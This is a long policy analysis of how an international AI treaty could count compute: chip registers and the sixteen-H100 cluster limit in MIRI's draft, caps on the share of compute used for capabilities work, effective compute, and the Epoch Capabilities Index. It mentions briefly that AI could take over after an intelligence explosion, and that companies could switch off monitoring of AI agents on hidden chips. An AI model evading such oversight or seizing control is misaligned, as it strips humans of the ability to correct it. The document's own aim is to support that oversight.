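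The MIRI draft relies mostly on counting the stock. Within 120 days, each government would have to submit a register of its chip clusters with their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction, so a country couldn't write chips off and repair them later. To track the flow, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The draft also lets the treaty's governing council cap annual production at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth, but it doesn't propose a figure.

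Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Controlling only new chips would therefore not be enough, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones.

A limit on the flow of new chips also takes effect slowly. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If annual sales have grown at that rate and chips last five years, the installed stock equals about 1.65 times the latest year's sales. If governments then froze annual sales at that level, the stock four years later would consist of five equal years of sales, and the computing power available to developers would have roughly tripled.

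Counting imports would require a different rule from the Protocol's, which ignores chemicals inside finished products. Most AI chips go into servers, so under the Protocol's rule, a country that bought all its servers ready-made would report no chip imports. Existing customs records are a poor substitute for a count of AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data service OEC, has to use the customs code for all processors and controllers as a proxy. Imports under that code came to $304 billion in 2023, while NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing in roughly the same year was $38.9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Most of the trade under that code must have been in other chips.

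It is also unclear where production takes place. A processor made in Taiwan to an American design may use memory from one country and go into a server built in another. Whichever definition of production the parties chose, a large share of the world total would probably be counted as Taiwan's, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States.

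A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI cautions that its estimates of chips smuggled into China leave out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent over the internet. Ownership doesn't show who uses a chip either, because most leading developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

### How well outsiders can count them

Researchers with no power to inspect have already produced rough totals. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI takes the company's reported revenue from AI computing, uses remarks in earnings calls to split it among chip models, and divides each share by an estimated price. NVIDIA's chief executive has said that the company shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Differences of 8% and 15% are respectable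 for an estimate from public information, but the test is not fully independent, because Epoch AI took the disclosure into account when it set its prices for the H100's generation. NVIDIA also discloses more than its competitors. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to combine outside analysts' estimates.

Another approach is to count installed machines, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does. Such counts miss machines that their compilers can't find. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such data to compare countries and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

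A treaty could combine the two methods. If inspectors recorded every chip leaving the factories, the national registers should add up to the number of chips produced, plus the older chips that governments had traced through sales records, minus the chips certified as destroyed. A shortfall would show that chips were missing, even if nobody knew where they were.

But even a small shortfall could be dangerous. If 1% of the world's CFCs go missing, the extra damage to the ozone layer is about 1%. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and 1% of that is 150,000. Those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which MIRI's ban begins, in under four hours at half their maximum 16-bit speed. A treaty meant to prevent a single dangerous model therefore needs a far more accurate count than the ozone treaty did.

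### The sixteen-chip limit

The draft therefore needs a threshold below which chips go uncounted. It requires governments to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared and monitored facility. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and adding a third in the same building exceeds it. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no sharp line between AI chips and others, so the definition includes any chips that could train or run AI models, even those in scientific supercomputers.

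The limit of 16 comes from the FLOP limits on training:

Time = FLOP of the run ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum 16-bit speed perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5). They take about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which a run needs approval, and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The table gives the same calculation for larger clusters, along with Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard a cluster of each size is to find.

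| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | Challenging |

MIRI's own times are half as long because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic. The draft treats 8-bit operations inconsistently, since each counts as half a 16-bit operation in a chip's rating but as a full operation in a training run's total.

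The clusters that are hardest to find are also too small to do much harm quickly, which helps the draft considerably. The difficult cases are clusters of a few hundred chips, which can complete a banned run in months and may be easy to hide. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster, but an appendix gives two years as the expected time to find those with 16 to 100 chips. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

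Some readers of the proposal thought the limit was far too strict. One calculated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. Even if better methods cut the necessary compute tenfold, the reader argued, 64 chips would still need about 50 years, so a limit of 64 should be safe.

The authors replied that the disagreement was about the training limit. They want to stop runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the size the reader had in mind. By their standard, 64 H100s are too many, because the cluster would reach that limit in about a year, or in six months with 8-bit arithmetic, which they said would double its speed.

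The reply will convince only someone who already accepts the limit of 10²⁴, because the number 16 has little other justification. But the reader's allowance for better methods does look too small. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, a tenfold gain takes about two years, not 50. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that at this pace the largest unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink threefold each year, from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. The limit can stay at 16 chips only if the draft's ban on research into better methods works.

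Others on MIRI's side might find 16 too generous. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* has a version of the definitions, *Article II*, with a footnote that describes the limit as twice what the book calls clearly safe, though probably still safe for some time. The choice between the two limits would affect few private individuals, as 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would affect small companies and universities more. They could keep their chips but might have to move them into a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as many customers of cloud companies already do.

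### What the rating leaves out

TPP measures only how fast a chip can do arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch numbers from its memory and exchange results with other chips, and either can slow it down.

Memory speed matters most when a model is producing text. For each new token, the chip has to read every active parameter, and it performs only about two operations on each. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit parameters. When it serves a single user, it performs about 3.4 trillion operations per second, a third of 1% of its rated speed. Companies raise that share by serving many users at once, so that each parameter is read once for all of them, but memory often still limits the chip's speed. In training, the chip processes many tokens together, so arithmetic speed matters more.

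Chips with the same rating can differ a good deal in practice. NVIDIA's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,840, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it over 40% faster. The two perform similarly on much training work, but the H200 is better at running large models. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of only about 2,370, or 0.15 H100-equivalents, yet it reads its memory faster than an H100 does. The draft would allow 107 H20s in an unmonitored cluster, and together they could read about eight times as much data per second as 16 H100s.

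The connections between chips matter more for training, because thousands of chips have to keep sharing their corrections to the model. According to Scher and colleagues, with the methods of 2025, chips on slow cables could run models but not effectively train large ones. Two countries with the same total TPP could therefore differ widely in their ability to train models. The draft's register lists the connections, but they don't affect the rating.

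Scher and colleagues defend the H100-equivalent by arguing that operations per second matter more than any other single specification, including memory. That is reasonable for a treaty about training, but the unit is becoming less accurate for running models. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Using that index, Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. If that continued for three years, a country could run more than five times as many agents without exceeding a fixed quota of H100-equivalents.

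The parties could instead weight chips by measured speed. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a public benchmark that runs current models on many kinds of chips. Its makers built it partly because fixed tests soon go out of date and companies submit software tuned to the test. A weight based on such measurements would change whenever engineers improved the software, so a country could exceed its quota without installing another chip. TPP avoids that problem because it depends only on the hardware. But governments that wanted to limit how many AI agents a country can run would have to revise the weights often or also examine how owners use their chips.

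## The case for counting compute by its use

In November 2026 several researchers proposed limits on the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. The company could own any number of chips and train a model of any size, as long as most of its chips were doing something else, such as processing customers' queries. Supporters call the aim "pacing", meaning to delay when AI reaches a given level of ability.

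This aim resembles the ozone treaty's more closely than MIRI's aim of stopping any single dangerous model does, because each hour of computing that a company moves out of research should lengthen the delay slightly, just as each cut in CFCs helped a little.

### From a log to a percentage

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed method. A company would log every job on its chips in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Each entry would record the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For a research job, the company would add the code, the datasets and any further jobs that the first one started. For a customer's job, it would add the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.

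The company would then convert the hours on different chips into H100-equivalents and sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, making or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models to help with any of these. Spare chips, chips that are down and new chips not yet in service would go into a separate idle category. The result is a percentage:

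Capabilities share = H100-equivalent hours of capabilities work ÷ all H100-equivalent hours, including idle ones

Dean and Larsen give an example of a company before and after a cut. The figures are illustrations, not measurements of a real company.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
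| Total capabilities share | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Even at 20%, the company could train very large models. A million H100-equivalents provide 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the company used its whole 20% for one training run, and the chips ran at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, the run would use about 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much as GPT-4's.

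Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its percentages with an account of its methods and likely errors. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from those it had not classed as capabilities work, with projects that used more compute more likely to be drawn. If 10% of the compute in those projects were mislabelled, a draw of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If 1% were mislabelled, the chance would be 26%. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

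An independent auditor would then check the report. Dean and Larsen call this arrangement a verified compute allocation disclosure. They judge the basic version too weak under adversarial pressure, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

How much a 6% error matters depends on the purpose. If the 6% refers to total compute, a company that reports using 20% for research might really be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reports. The cap would still have cut research by more than half. But a measurement with the same error would be useless for enforcing a ban on single runs, because 6% of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their maximum speed, could complete a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

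Companies have begun to publish some figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three measures for tracking progress, including compute allocation. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is a share of research compute, not of all the company's compute, so nobody could use it to check a cap like Dean and Larsen's.

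### Why other limits might need the same accounts

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks accounts of how companies use their compute are necessary for almost any restriction on AI development except switching the chips off. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade nearly every rule by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody is watching. Auditors therefore have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that the company has no others.

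Auditors can enforce a rule requiring approval before a large training run only if they know that no unapproved run is under way in any data centre. Enforcing a delay before companies may use new models in their own research requires the same kind of check. Even a rule that only requires safeguards, such as monitoring what AI agents do, fails if a company can turn the safeguards off on hidden chips. A requirement to switch chips off is the exception, presumably because an idle chip has no use to classify.

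Lifland, who claims only medium confidence, argues convincingly that a full inventory is needed, along with some knowledge of what each chip is doing. It is less clear that every rule needs the particular categories Dean and Larsen propose. An inspector enforcing MIRI's ban has to know whether a group of chips is training a model and how large the run is, but not whether the run is meant to make the model more capable or safer, which is much harder to determine.

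Lifland also argues that a limit on training runs leaves out research. If a government delays large runs while research continues, companies accumulate better methods that they haven't yet used. Other countries could steal these methods before the government approves a run, and AI ability could jump once it does. A cap on all capabilities work would slow the research as well.

How much it would slow research is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which researchers supply ideas and computers test them:

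Rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A cut from 66% to 20% leaves a company with 30% of its former research compute. With the same labour, progress would continue at 58% of its former speed (0.30^0.45). But AI agents now do part of the labour, and they run on the capped chips too. If they did all of it, labour would also fall to 30%, and so would the speed of progress. The cap would therefore slow progress more as companies automated their research, which is when its supporters most want it to work.

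Barnett (2025) examined how much compute went into 36 improvements in the methods for training models, and was sceptical that caps on compute alone would achieve much. The two views are compatible to some extent, since a company under a cap would presumably drop its most wasteful experiments first and keep those that need little compute.

Larsen and Dean (2026) introduced their proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, where they roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They thought a year was probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and wanted governments to use that time to set up something more durable. They said they had published quickly and were not very confident in any given detail.

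### Sorting work by purpose

The ozone treaty's accountants rarely need to know what a chemical is for, except when a factory uses it as feedstock. Unlike a tonne of CFC-11, a GPU-hour has no fixed weight. A chip may do identical arithmetic whether it is generating code for a paying customer or for the next model to learn from, but only the compute used for the next model counts towards the cap.

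The purpose can also change after the work is done. Suppose a company answers customers' questions in March, reports the hours as customer service, and in June decides to train a model on the conversations. The March report was accurate at the time but is now wrong. Dean and Larsen have a category for customer use that feeds into training, which deals with this case, but the treaty would need a rule for correcting old reports.

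Research is harder to sort than customer service. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, can make it safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They grant that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little, as long as a company can't use its exempt compute in ways that greatly advance its models.

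Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and under which a cut in capabilities work slows progress even if companies rename their projects to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all these conditions. They reject that only because they want companies to be able to use the remaining compute for safety research and to keep serving the public, which spreads both the power of the models and knowledge of what they can do.

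Westover and Sheffield accept a definition that is deliberately too broad, arguing that counting harmless work as capabilities work is a smaller mistake than exempting work that speeds up AI. They also ignore activities that use little compute, since misclassifying those barely changes the total. If experts still couldn't agree, they would consider removing the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

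This approach is sensible for a limit, but safety research with useful side effects would count against the same cap on hours as research that only makes models stronger. A company short of hours would be tempted to drop the safety research.

An earlier proposal avoids much of the sorting. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that a company had published the results of its safety research and, with limited exceptions, the code, so they would not have to decide whether the research was really about safety. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

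An outsider can confirm publication, which makes it a better basis for a count than purpose. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies might keep their best code out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant. The project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

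There is also some reason to count safety work directly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that can move computing from customers or capabilities research to safety research. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing from customers alone reduces the chance to 51%. The best rule that Gan tested, which also cuts capabilities research, lowers it by less than one further percentage point. But the model's regulator has to meet a deadline for every new level of ability, which limits how much it can gain from delay, the main benefit Dean and Larsen seek.

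### From a company's percentage to a country's total

An AI treaty would have to convert percentages into amounts of computing before it could use them as the ozone treaty uses ODP-tonnes. Suppose a company cut the share of its computing used for capabilities work from 66% to 20%, and its total computing then tripled within a year, as the world's did in 2025. That 20% would equal 60% of all the computing it had owned at the start, so the company would have kept its promise while using almost as much computing for capabilities work as before.

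Applying the same percentage cap to every country also preserves the larger country's advantage. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If one country has 9 million H100-equivalents and the other 1 million, a 20% cap leaves the first with 1.8 million for research and the second with 200,000. Parrack expects such an advantage to matter more as AI improves, because more chips will mean more AI researchers. China would therefore have little reason to think that the same percentage cap demands an equal sacrifice from both countries.

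A treaty could instead limit a sum:

National capabilities compute = total H100-equivalent hours of capabilities work in the country during the year

Governments could cut and trade this total like any other national quota, but they would need accounts from far more organisations than the few that Dean and Larsen have in mind. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the developers of the most advanced models. A government would have to account for that compute too, if only to show that nobody was using it for capabilities research.

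Some of that compute is hard to assign to anyone. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI calls it debatable whether to credit OpenAI and Anthropic with the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run the two developers' models for customers. Epoch AI is also unsure how much of Google DeepMind's computing supports Google's ordinary business. Counting chip-hours where the chips are located would settle the first question for a treaty, but not the second.

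The parties would also need one written definition of capabilities work and someone to rule on disputed cases. Dean and Larsen let each company classify its own work, with an auditor checking. Under a treaty, a country would gain a great deal from a generous reading of "safety research", so each government would have an interest in backing its own companies' classifications.

A treaty also could not rely on the same penalties. Dean and Larsen want companies to make these disclosures where false statements are punishable, eventually in their financial reports, so that executives have a personal reason to get them right. Those penalties would not deter a government that helps its companies misreport. Scientists can check CFC reports against CFC levels in the atmosphere, but a chip-hour leaves no equivalent trace of what it was used for.

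The count would therefore depend on inspectors with deep access, and even friendly inspectors have trouble publishing what they see. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory would need to see much the same material, and the company would have far stronger reasons to refuse.

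A scientific brief from the United Nations (2025) is more optimistic, listing the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. The AI Futures Project thinks that an international version would probably need not only auditors but also measures such as devices that monitor the network connections between chips, and perhaps the publication of all AI research. It suggests that if governments have prepared none of this, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

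Finally, if the treaty collapsed, companies could reverse a compute cap faster than limits on CFCs. A chemical company that has closed a CFC plant needs time and money to reopen it. Under a compute cap, the chips would still be running, and a company could move them from customers back to research almost at once. The AI Futures Project warns that this spare computing could produce very rapid progress after an agreement ended. It also proposes that governments measure what the models can do while the limits are in force, and adjust the required shares accordingly.

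## The case for weighting by capability

Two training runs can use the same number of FLOP and produce very different models because one developer has better methods. A plain count of FLOP treats the runs as equal, just as unweighted tonnes would treat halon-1301 and CFC-11 as equal. An AI treaty could correct for this by multiplying each run's FLOP by a factor for how efficient the developer's methods are, or by ignoring compute and limiting what the finished model can do.

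### Effective compute

Researchers call the weighted quantity effective compute:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

To estimate the multiplier, they choose a reference method and a standard of performance, usually a certain error in predicting text that the model has not seen. They then find how much compute each method needs to reach that standard:

Efficiency multiplier = compute the reference method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

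If the reference method needs 6 × 10²² FLOP to reach the same capability that the new one reaches with 2 × 10²², the multiplier is 3, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁴. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates from data on hundreds of language models that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The multiplier is much less stable than an ODP, though both compare something with a fixed reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, which takes larger runs. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for compute budgets in 2023, the paper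 estimates that even an early transformer would have a 352-fold advantage. A treaty would therefore need a different transformer multiplier for each size of run, whereas the ozone treaty lists a single ODP for halon-1301.

A treaty could not simply list a multiplier for each technique. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time, and multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold gain. When they applied all the improvements to the same model, the gain was 7.9-fold.

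The choice of reference also matters more for AI than for ozone. If the Protocol had used CFC-113 instead of CFC-11, every ODP would be 1.25 times as large and no comparison between chemicals would change. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same newer technique. Their multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. A government that wanted large runs to count for less would therefore have a reason to argue for the transformer as the reference. The same dispute could arise over the reference year, since a later year usually means a better reference method.

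Finally, the multiplier depends on the test used. A treaty that measured only error in predicting text would leave out gains from training that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute, though such models cost more to run.

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests each time effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, later that year, called for them each time it doubled. These increases triggered tests but were not limits. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 still uses effective compute, to illustrate what the company means by a doubled rate of AI progress.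 If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes danger thresholds from the recent policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those thresholds describe abilities, expected harm or a rate of progress, and none is an amount of effective compute.

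### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A treaty that limited ability directly would need a scale for it. A single test won't do for long, because models soon score close to 100% and the test can no longer tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 tests, or benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

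Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, but one has a slope of 0.21 and the other 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on the first and 59% on the second. Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit a large table of actual scores. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the method can put a weak old model and a strong new one on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both. It uses no information about compute or release dates, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains.

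The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a 10-point gain as, in theory, equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about need not rise in equal steps with it. When the index began, for example, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if a model can complete it about half the time.

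Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An ECI score can't serve as a weight the way an ODP does, because the zero point of its scale is arbitrary. A model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130, so multiplying FLOP by the score would produce a meaningless number. A government also can't add scores together, since a total of 480 for three models at 160 would have no meaning. The index could support a ceiling on each model but not a national total.

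Even as a ceiling, it has gaps. Scores shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new models and benchmarks, so a model just under the limit could go over it without changing. A highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, so one that could only design viruses might pass easily. Epoch AI also publishes indices for separate fields, including a Cyber ECI that uses additional benchmarks of hacking ability. Such an index is closer to an ODP, which measures one specific harm.

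### How one proposal arrived at 205 points

To turn ECI points into a weight, somebody has to say how much more dangerous a model becomes with each point. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous ptd (November 2026) does this without a model of the harm. ptd asks companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach that score.

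The 25% is the middle of a range for nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs at the low end. For the 205, ptd compares the Chernobyl disaster, at $700 billion in damage, with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd considers arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at roughly $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack was GPT-6 Astra, at 169 points. The link between the two is an assumption that danger doubles every 5 points:

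Relative danger = 2^((ECI − 169) ÷ 5)

Chernobyl's damage was about 156 times the middle estimate for the hack, which is 7.3 doublings, or 36 points. Adding 36 to 169 gives the target of 205.

The formula gives GPT-6 Astra a weight of 1, as CFC-11 has in the ozone treaty. Claude Fable 5.2 would have a weight of 2, and a model with a score of 205 would have a weight of nearly 150. The weight doubles every 5 points, a figure that comes from METR's time horizon, but nothing shows that a model that can handle tasks twice as long does twice the damage. If danger doubled every 3 points, the same calculation would give a score of 191 instead of 205, and if it doubled every 10, it would give 242. At 14 points a year, models would reach those two scores more than three years apart. The only data on harm come from two disasters, and one of them did not involve AI.

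ptd calls the assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate" and admits that the commitment would not be enough. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms the best human experts at 210 points, only five above the target. The proposal's purpose is to set a precedent that companies might accept, and for that a round figure may do. A treaty that used the weight to compare one country's models with another's would need better evidence.

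### Starting from the harm

Anterola and colleagues try to supply that evidence. They note that companies' safety thresholds differ so much that outsiders can't compare them or check whether a model has crossed one. For misuse, they propose expected harm as a common unit:

Expected harm = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet and lower for restricted access, and it may be higher for a model that anyone can download.

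The calculation for cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Public access to a model as able as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would, by this calculation, add $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added yearly cost below $1 billion, the level of damage at which a California law treats a single incident as catastrophic, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

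The $500 billion figure could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result changes in proportion. Even at the bottom of that range, public access would add more than $13 billion a year, far above the benchmark. But Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves, including how much AI helps attackers, and they left out the help AI gives defenders. They describe the result as a first pass for illustration.

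The proposed limit is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, not on this calculation. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps at least some of the time, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. No model did this before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. To avoid reacting to a lucky attempt, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval specified, a single success in any number of attempts is enough, so the rule gives little protection against luck.

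For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that no limit is possible yet. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against experience. No accepted test covers the whole path from planning an attack to carrying it out. The hardest stages involve laboratory skill, where AI's effect is least certain.

For AI that speeds up AI research, they use the ECI instead of expected harm. A company would cross the threshold if its scores rose at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Anthropic's best score on its own version of the index rose by 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, below the threshold. This is a sensible use of the index, because calculating a rate requires only the differences between scores,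 not a meaningful zero. But the factor of five comes from OpenAI's existing policy, not from an estimate of harm.

A harm-based weight for AI therefore exists only as a method, and hacking is the only danger for which there are numbers to put into it. To set a single weight for all dangers, governments would also have to agree which harms to count and over what period.

### Two runs with the same compute

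A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the weight. Suppose a treaty uses the methods of 2024 as its reference and bans runs above 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Two companies each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, one using the reference methods and the other using newer methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
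| Multiplier in a test run of 10²³ FLOP | 1 | 3 |
| Effective compute by that multiplier | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Multiplier at full size | 1 | 4.5 |
| Effective compute by that multiplier | 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

The second run is legal if inspectors use the multiplier from the test run but illegal if they use the full-size multiplier, which they can't measure until the company has finished the run.

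The weight of the first company's model could also change. If the company later trains the model to reason, and the gain is equivalent to ten times the compute, its weight rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, well over the limit. A government that approved the original run would have approved a less capable model than the one the company now has.

### Weights known before the act

The parallel with ODPs is weakest here. An ODP is a property of a molecule, so a company that plans to make 100 tonnes of CFC-113 knows beforehand that they will count as 80 ODP-tonnes. Developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, and those abilities can grow afterwards. In the simulated network attack, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Better tools can also improve results. If the weight is meant to reflect harm, it also depends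 on who has access, so the same model would have a different weight inside the company than on the internet.

A national quota might still work if a model's weight were known only after training, though it would be awkward. The government could count each training run at a provisional weight, test the finished model, and deduct any difference from the next year's quota. It could do the same after each upgrade, unless the company had published the model's parameters and people in other countries were upgrading it. But a later deduction would be useless in a treaty meant to prevent even one catastrophic model.

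The best reply is that developers can forecast the weight. The second company in the example could have compared its methods with the reference in several small runs. If it had found a multiplier of 2 at 10²¹ FLOP and 3 at 10²³, the trend would have implied a multiplier of 4.5 at 10²⁵. The treaty could then double the forecast as a safety margin. The planned run would count as 9 × 10²⁵, and the company would have to cut it to about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than half its planned size, to stay within the limit. The Protocol's rule for HCFCs with uncertain ODPs is similarly cautious.

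Forecasts of this kind can work well when methods improve smoothly with scale. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that some improvements look modest in small runs and become important only in large ones, and that a method could do worse at first. In a well-known case from 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small runs to work out how developers should divide compute between parameters and training tokens, and they recommended too few tokens. The error made little difference at the sizes they had tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, more than a twofold margin would have covered. A tenfold margin would have been enough, but it would also have cut the permitted compute to roughly a tenth.

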